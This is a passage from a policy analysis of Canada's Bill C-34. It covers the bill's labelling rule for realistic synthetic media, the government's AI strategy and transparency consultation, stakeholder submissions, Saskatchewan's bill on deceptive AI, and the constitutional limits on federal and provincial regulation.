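On 10 June 2026, eight weeks after the heritage committee presented its report, the federal government introduced a bill that would make large social media services label realistic synthetic pictures, video and sound. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), also called the Safe Social Media Act, is mainly about protecting children and limiting harmful content online, and its labelling rule takes up two short sections. Parliament has not passed the bill yet.

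The bill would carry out only a small part of recommendation 3. It places no labelling duty on broadcasters, museums, booksellers or the companies that build AI models. It also does not address the consent rule for AI training in recommendation 1(c). The government has separately asked the public whether it should go further on labels. Saskatchewan has introduced its own bill against deceptive AI content.

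### The government's reply to the committee

The government's formal response to the committee's report was due by 12 August 2026. Web searches for the report's title and for "Government response to CHPC report #4" (CHPC is the committee's abbreviation) did not find it. The government may well have replied, because the searches did not cover news reports or the committee's own page for the study, and search engines can take time to list new documents. Without the response, the best evidence of the government's position on recommendations 1, 3 and 4 is what it has introduced and published since April.

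Ministers have responded to this committee before, in a letter to its chair, Lisa Hepfner, about technology companies' resistance to regulation. The letter, the Government of Canada's *Government Response to CHPC Report #1*, addresses one of the three older reports that members readopted in September 2025.

### What Bill C-34 counts as synthetic

In the bill, synthetic content means an audio or visual representation of "a person, object, place, entity or event" that people are likely to mistake for an authentic recording. It must be made by electronic or mechanical means, including AI and older tools, so a fake photograph made by hand in Photoshop would count. The definition would exclude machine-written novels and AI cartoons.

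Under Recommendation 3, whether content needs a label depends on how it was made, whereas under the bill it depends mainly on whether the content could fool people. This difference changes the outcome for several of the cases from the hearings, assuming they all appeared on YouTube. The synthetic singer of The Velvet Sundown would probably need a label under the bill, because many listeners would take the voice for a real person's. Brenda Lee's Spanish vocal and Randy Travis's recreated voice would probably need one too, even though both singers approved of the recordings. A clip of a de-aged actor is harder to classify, since fans of the film would know what they were watching but other people might take it for old footage. The AI summary of a news story would need no label because it is text.

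The definition has no exception for art or satire, although the bill's definition of terrorism content excludes material with a legitimate purpose in journalism, education or art. A new regulator could create similar exemptions for synthetic content, because the labelling duty covers only content that meets criteria the regulator sets in regulations. It could also use those criteria to limit the duty to, for example, fake videos of public figures. Until it adopts criteria, platforms would probably not have to label anything under the main duty.

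### Which services would have to label it

The bill defines a social media service as a website or app whose main purpose is to let users communicate across provincial or national borders by viewing and sharing content. Livestreaming and pornography services also count. The duties would apply to services above a certain number of users, which Cabinet would set later. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube would almost certainly exceed it.

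Spotify may fall outside the definition, because although its users can share playlists, most use it to listen to a catalogue. In that case, the rule would cover The Velvet Sundown's songs on YouTube but not the same songs on Spotify. A CBC television program would also need no label on air, although YouTube might have to add one to a clip from it. Amazon's bookstore is a shop, so the dubious Mark Carney biographies would not need labels even if the bill covered text.

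Cabinet could add a smaller service if it found a significant risk that users could reach harmful content there. The bill lists seven kinds of harmful content, including terrorism content and content used to bully a child, but not synthetic content. A small site full of fake videos of cabinet ministers could therefore stay outside the rule unless it also carried something on the list. Private messages are exempt, so a platform would not have to label a faked recording that a fraudster sent directly to a victim.

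Companies that run large chatbots would have to reduce the risk that users mistake the chatbot for a person, but they would not have to mark the pictures or recordings it generates.

### How strict the duty is

A platform would have to take "adequate measures" to label synthetic content, as far as is reasonable for it. The Digital Safety Commission of Canada, a regulator that the bill would create, would judge what is adequate and reasonable. It would have to consider how well the measures detect synthetic content, how well they avoid mislabelling other content, whether identification is technically feasible, and the size and resources of the service.

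This is more realistic than recommendation 3. A platform can easily read a file's C2PA metadata, and the Commission would have good grounds to act against one that read the metadata but showed users nothing. The Commission could hardly expect a platform to catch every fake from an openly released model that adds no mark. The bill does not require platforms to search proactively for harmful content, but that protection does not explicitly cover synthetic content, so they would probably have to do some searching for it.

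The Commission must take wrong labels into account, which is an improvement on the committee's proposals because they did not mention them. A musician whose real recording was labelled "synthetic" would still have no formal appeal under the bill. She could write to the Commission about the platform's measures, but the bill's complaint procedure covers only sexual content involving children and intimate images shared without consent.

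The label must identify an item "as being synthetic content". The bill does not prescribe a symbol, wording or size, or expressly require the label to be visible, so the Commission would have to settle these points by regulation. Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments suggest that the wording could affect how much people believe a post. A rule that also covers hand-made fakes could not use "AI-Generated" for everything.

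The bill contains a separate labelling rule for harmful posts that automated accounts have made more prominent. The rule depends on how a post spread, so a hateful message written by a person could need the label if a network of bots had promoted it.

Each platform would have to publish a plan describing its labelling measures and how effective they are. Outsiders could use these plans to compare services, which they can now do only by running tests like Indicator's. However, companies could leave confidential technical information out of the public version, and some would probably try to withhold their detectors' error rates by calling them confidential.

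A company that broke the labelling rule could face a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Each day would count as a separate violation. A company would avoid the penalty if it proved due diligence. Missing one video would rarely be a violation, because the duty is to have adequate measures. The Commission could also order the company to comply. Disobeying an order would be an offence, with a maximum fine of $20 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

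### Where the bill stands

Bill C-34 is now before the heritage committee, so some of the members who asked for labels may be able to amend the government's version. The House had debated the bill over several days in October, and Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, reported on 5 November that the committee had planned at least 16 hours of hearings. He criticized the government for leaving dozens of important issues to future regulations. One MP had argued that settling them all in the bill would take 1,500 pages, which Geist called implausible. The criteria for labels are among the issues left to regulations.

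Culture minister Marc Miller appeared before the committee on 1 December, and Geist testified later that day. Geist's opening remarks, in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026), were about the proposed ban on accounts for children under 16, the reliance on regulations, and online hate. Those subjects have dominated the debate. By 5 December the committee had one day of testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026).

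The Liberals could not outvote the opposition on this committee when it studied AI. They now have a majority, and MediaPolicy.ca expects Miller to decide which amendments succeed. He told members that he was open to changes, but the blog thinks ministers seldom mean this when they say it. The bill will very probably pass in some form, but it still has to pass a final vote in the House and then the Senate. Cabinet would then choose when the law takes effect, and the Commission would have to write the labelling criteria. No platform will have to label anything under it before 2027, and a later date is more likely.

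### The bill beside recommendations 3 and 4

| | Recommendation 3 | Recommendation 4 | Bill C-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | All fully AI-generated content | AI-assisted content | Realistic synthetic images, video and audio, made with or without AI |
| Text | Probably included | Probably included | Excluded |
| Who must act | Platforms, broadcasters, public institutions, cultural organizations and possibly others | Left open | Large social media services, plus any that Cabinet adds |
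| Label | Standardized, visible, understandable | Easily identifiable, with metadata, watermarks or similar | Must identify content as synthetic; details left to regulations |
| Fully generated or assisted | Covers fully generated content | Distinguishes the two | No distinction |
| Mistaken labels | Not addressed | Not addressed | One factor in judging a platform's measures |
| Regulator | None named | None named | Digital Safety Commission |
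| Penalties | None proposed | None proposed | Up to $10 million or 3% of revenue; more for disobeying an order |

The government's bill goes further than the committee's proposals on enforcement but is much narrower in scope. It is more useful than the proposals against a faked video of a bank run, which could do real damage within hours, but does much less for the book buyers and music listeners whom the committee's witnesses described.

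The bill does almost nothing for recommendation 4. Travis's song would carry the same "synthetic" label as a song by an entirely synthetic singer, and Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that many listeners would assume AI had made both. The Commission can prescribe labelling measures, so it could perhaps require separate wording for altered and fully generated recordings, but the bill does not oblige it to.

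### The national AI strategy

The government launched its national strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026, six days before it introduced C-34. That summer, the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), outlined the strategy in a discussion paper, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* (2026). According to the paper, the government promised to work on helping Canadians understand when they are dealing with AI systems and AI-generated content. It did not promise a labelling law. ISED wrote that it would use the public's answers to decide whether further action was needed.

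The government's firmer commitments are about AI safety in general. It is putting $50 million into expanding the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which funds and carries out research, and is developing a certification program for trustworthy AI systems. Certification could help businesses choose software, but listeners would not be able to use it to find out whether a song was AI-generated.

Parliament has passed two narrower laws, one on non-consensual sexualized deepfakes and another on AI misinformation in elections. These are closer to recommendation 8, on regulating harmful outcomes. The federal government has so far moved faster on particular harms than on labelling AI-generated content.

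ISED's list of measures under the strategy's pillar on protecting Canadians includes no change to the Copyright Act, but the strategy has five other pillars, so the list alone does not settle what the government intends on copyright. Earlier, after a consultation on copyright and generative AI, the government said it would consider ways to make the market clearer and examine how a "balanced" approach to text and data mining could support both creators and innovation, according to a summary by the law firm Cassels. That position commits the government to neither an exception nor a consent rule, so both Michael Geist and the songwriters' representatives could find some support in it.

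The government has come closer to recommendation 1(b), on disclosing the sources of training data. ISED acknowledged that creators want to know whether a developer used their works, so that they can negotiate licences or enforce their rights. But it also asked how much detail developers could feasibly provide and how to protect their commercial secrets. Technology companies had raised similar concerns in the copyright consultation and warned that disclosure rules could make Canada's AI industry less competitive. A list of every work in a training set would be the most useful to a songwriter but the hardest for a developer to produce, and ISED has not said what it would accept.

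### What the government asked about labels

Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa wants the public's input on AI transparency rules* that ISED opened its consultation on 23 July 2026. The consultation closed on 22 September. People could answer an anonymous survey or send a written submission. AI-generated content was the first of five subjects. The others were people's interactions with AI systems, information about those systems, serious incidents, and AI agents.

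The discussion paper's chapter on AI-generated content does not mention the heritage committee's report in its main text, but it covers many of the questions the committee left open. ISED asked what a label is for. Telling people whenever AI played a part would require labels on an enormous amount of content, far more than exposing content that misrepresents reality. The committee never chose clearly between these aims, and C-34 adopts the second.

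ISED also gave four examples on which it thought reasonable people could disagree:

- a phone photograph that AI software processes before saving it
- an article that a journalist drafts with AI and then largely rewrites
- a real photograph that a designer alters with AI tools
- a song with an AI backing track and a person's own vocals

A broad rule for AI-assisted content could require labels on all four. Under C-34, the designer's photograph would be the most likely to need one, if it still looked authentic. The phone picture might need one if the software had invented detail, but ordinary sharpening surely would not make it synthetic.

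Meta has already tried a broad label. According to ISED, the company's early system flagged photographs after minor retouching, critics called the label too broad to mean anything, and Meta then changed how it applied the label. This is useful evidence against a literal version of recommendation 4 because the complaints came from real use, not an experiment. ISED also warned that people may stop noticing labels if they appear everywhere and may assume that unlabelled content is authentic.

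ISED was also sceptical about some of the technology. It called text watermarks "brittle and easy to remove" and said many experts think they are not ready for reliable use, but it described marks on pictures, audio and video as better developed. It also reported a concern, which the committee had overlooked, that a system for tracing content could identify the person who published it. A satirist or a source inside a company might need to label content without revealing their name. C2PA's option to delete identifying statements would help, and a government that made provenance data compulsory would need to protect that option.

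The department asked who should be responsible for transparency and noted that C-34 would place no duties on those who develop or deploy AI systems that produce synthetic content. Canada has only voluntary expectations for them. A 2023 federal code of conduct recommends that developers provide a free and reliable way to detect their systems' output. When Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detectors in August 2026, they found that the code had not led to anything like universal detection.

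Another question was whether people would trust online content more if they could tell whether a person or an AI system had made it. Many respondents will presumably say yes. Their answers will show what people who choose to fill in a government survey want, but experiments are much better evidence of the effects of labels.

The law firm Miller Thomson noted that the government could respond with a law, guidance, technical standards, literacy programs or purchasing rules. Some of these would be quick. The Treasury Board, the Cabinet committee that sets administrative rules for federal departments, would not need a new Act to require departments to label their own AI-generated pictures and videos. That would carry out the part of recommendation 3 about public institutions, at least for those under federal control.

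### What lawyers and creators wanted

The Canadian Bar Association's summary of its own submission, *Advancing AI transparency* (CBA National, 2026), recommends disclosure only where people would reasonably take AI-generated or AI-altered content as authentic. The lawyers' association saw no need for a label where AI helped to produce something without changing what it represents. It also preferred tiered labels to a single "contains AI" tag.

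Its test gives sensible results in most of the hard cases. Colour correction would need no label because it does not change what a film scene represents. Lee's new vocal does change what the recording represents, because it presents her as having sung in Spanish. A tiered label could explain that AI had translated a real singer's voice. The test resembles the one in C-34, but the association's summary does not limit it to social media or to pictures and sound.

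The test is weaker when part of a work's value is that a person made it. A reader who paid for a human biographer's judgment could feel cheated by a machine-written biography even if every statement in it were true. Whether people would "take as authentic" such a book depends on whether authenticity means accurate contents or a human author. The test is also hard to apply in practice, because the same generated photograph might need a label in a newspaper but not in an art gallery, and the company whose model made it cannot know where it will end up. The company would have to add a hidden mark to every picture and leave the visible label to whoever publishes it.

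*An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (Geist, 2026) makes a different proposal, with three duties: to disclose AI companies' safety policies, to disclose the works in training data, and to report each year on government and police demands for user data. The second duty would achieve much of recommendation 1(b), which shows that Geist and the committee agree on a lot, though not on consent. None of the duties covers labels, but Geist argued that C-34's labelling rule does not fully solve the problem of identifying synthetic content that can mislead.

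The bill's text suggests he is right about that. It leaves out written content, private messages, shops and most small services, and fraudsters use several of these. ISED's paper cites a KPMG survey in which nearly three-quarters of large Canadian businesses said that AI-powered fraud had cost them between 1% and 5% of a year's profits. Deepfake documents and phone calls in an executive's cloned voice were two of the most common methods. Labels on Facebook would not have stopped a false invoice or a phone call. The losses may be overstated, because KPMG sells advice on preventing fraud and the figures are the companies' own estimates.

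A wider labelling law would not stop fraudsters either, since they would not comply. Parliament could most usefully close the gap for AI developers by requiring them to mark what their systems produce, as the EU does. Platforms would then have a dependable marker to look for, and could label much more of the content that C-34's duty to label already covers.

Creators' groups had made their case before either the bill or the discussion paper appeared. The CDCE, a coalition of cultural organizations headed by Marie-Julie Desrochers, contributed to the 2025 consultation on the AI strategy and to the earlier one on copyright. Desrochers had asked the heritage committee for labels on works made entirely with AI, but C-34 does not fit that request well. Under the bill, an AI-generated novel or cartoon would not be labelled, but a human singer's recording could be if AI had restored part of the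 voice.

### Saskatchewan's bill against deception

Saskatchewan Premier Scott Moe's government promised a law against the misuse of AI in its throne speech of 27 October 2026, according to paNOW's *Senior care, MAID and AI* (2026). It introduced the bill on 17 November. Simes (2026), in *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting use of fake AI content to deceive public*, described it as a crackdown on AI used to deceive the public. Global News' *Bill targeting fake, deceptive AI content introduced in Saskatchewan* (2026) refers to both deceptive and illegal uses.

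Kervin (2026) reported in *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content* that the province calls the bill Canada's first legislative framework for deceptive AI. That may be true of a law about deceptive AI in general, but Parliament had already dealt with election deepfakes and sexualized deepfakes. Moe's party has a majority in the legislature, so the bill will probably pass.

A rule against deception, unlike a general labelling requirement, depends on whether someone used AI content to mislead people. An AI-generated lullaby would need a label under recommendation 3 but would not break a rule against deception. A fake video of a minister announcing a bank closure would be an obvious target. A forger's album released under a real singer's name could be another, even with a correct AI label.

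Such a rule burdens honest artists much less than a general labelling requirement does, which makes it easier to defend under the Charter. But it is harder to enforce quickly, because officials usually have to find the person responsible and show what the content led people to believe, and perhaps also that the person meant to mislead them. By then the video may have a million views. A platform can label an uploaded file within seconds if it carries a valid mark, without proof of motive.

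Kervin noted that Saskatchewan's bill would also require people to disclose their use of AI in certain circumstances, so it partly combines the two approaches. Its overlap with the committee's proposals depends on those circumstances. For example, a duty that applied only to political advertising would not help musicians. But a duty on the people who make or post content could complement C-34, since platforms rely heavily on uploaders to declare what they have posted.

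Since 2023, Quebec has required businesses to tell people when a decision about them, such as a refusal of credit, is based entirely on automated processing of personal information. Ontario requires employers to disclose that they use AI in hiring. Both rules cover how organizations treat individuals, and neither requires anyone to tell readers that AI wrote a book.

### What Ottawa and the provinces can each regulate

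Copyright is a federal subject under Canada's constitution, so no province could enact recommendation 1(c). Broadcasting and telecommunications are also federal. C-34 defines a social media service by its "interprovincial or international" communication, which matches Parliament's authority over communications networks that cross provincial borders.

Provinces control property and civil rights, which include most contracts, consumer protection and local trade. They also run schools, which limits what Ottawa can do alone about the AI literacy strategy in recommendation 9. Provincial consumer laws can sometimes affect a federal field such as broadcasting. In *Quebec v. Kellogg's* (1978), the Supreme Court of Canada let Quebec stop Kellogg's from using cartoons in television advertising for children, because the province was regulating the advertiser and not the station. By the same reasoning,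 Saskatchewan could probably penalize a local business for a deceptive AI advertisement, wherever it ran.

A single federal law for "all relevant sectors", as the committee proposed, would be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. In *Labatt Breweries v. Canada* (1980), the Court struck down federal standards for which beers could be called "light", and held that Parliament could not use its power over trade to regulate a single industry in such detail. In 1995, the Court accepted that compulsory tobacco warnings fell within federal power, because protecting health is a recognized purpose of criminal law, which is federal. Preventing fraud is another, so Parliament could act against AI content used to defraud people. It would have a harder time justifying compulsory labels on AI-generated novels sold without deception, and might need the provinces to require those instead.
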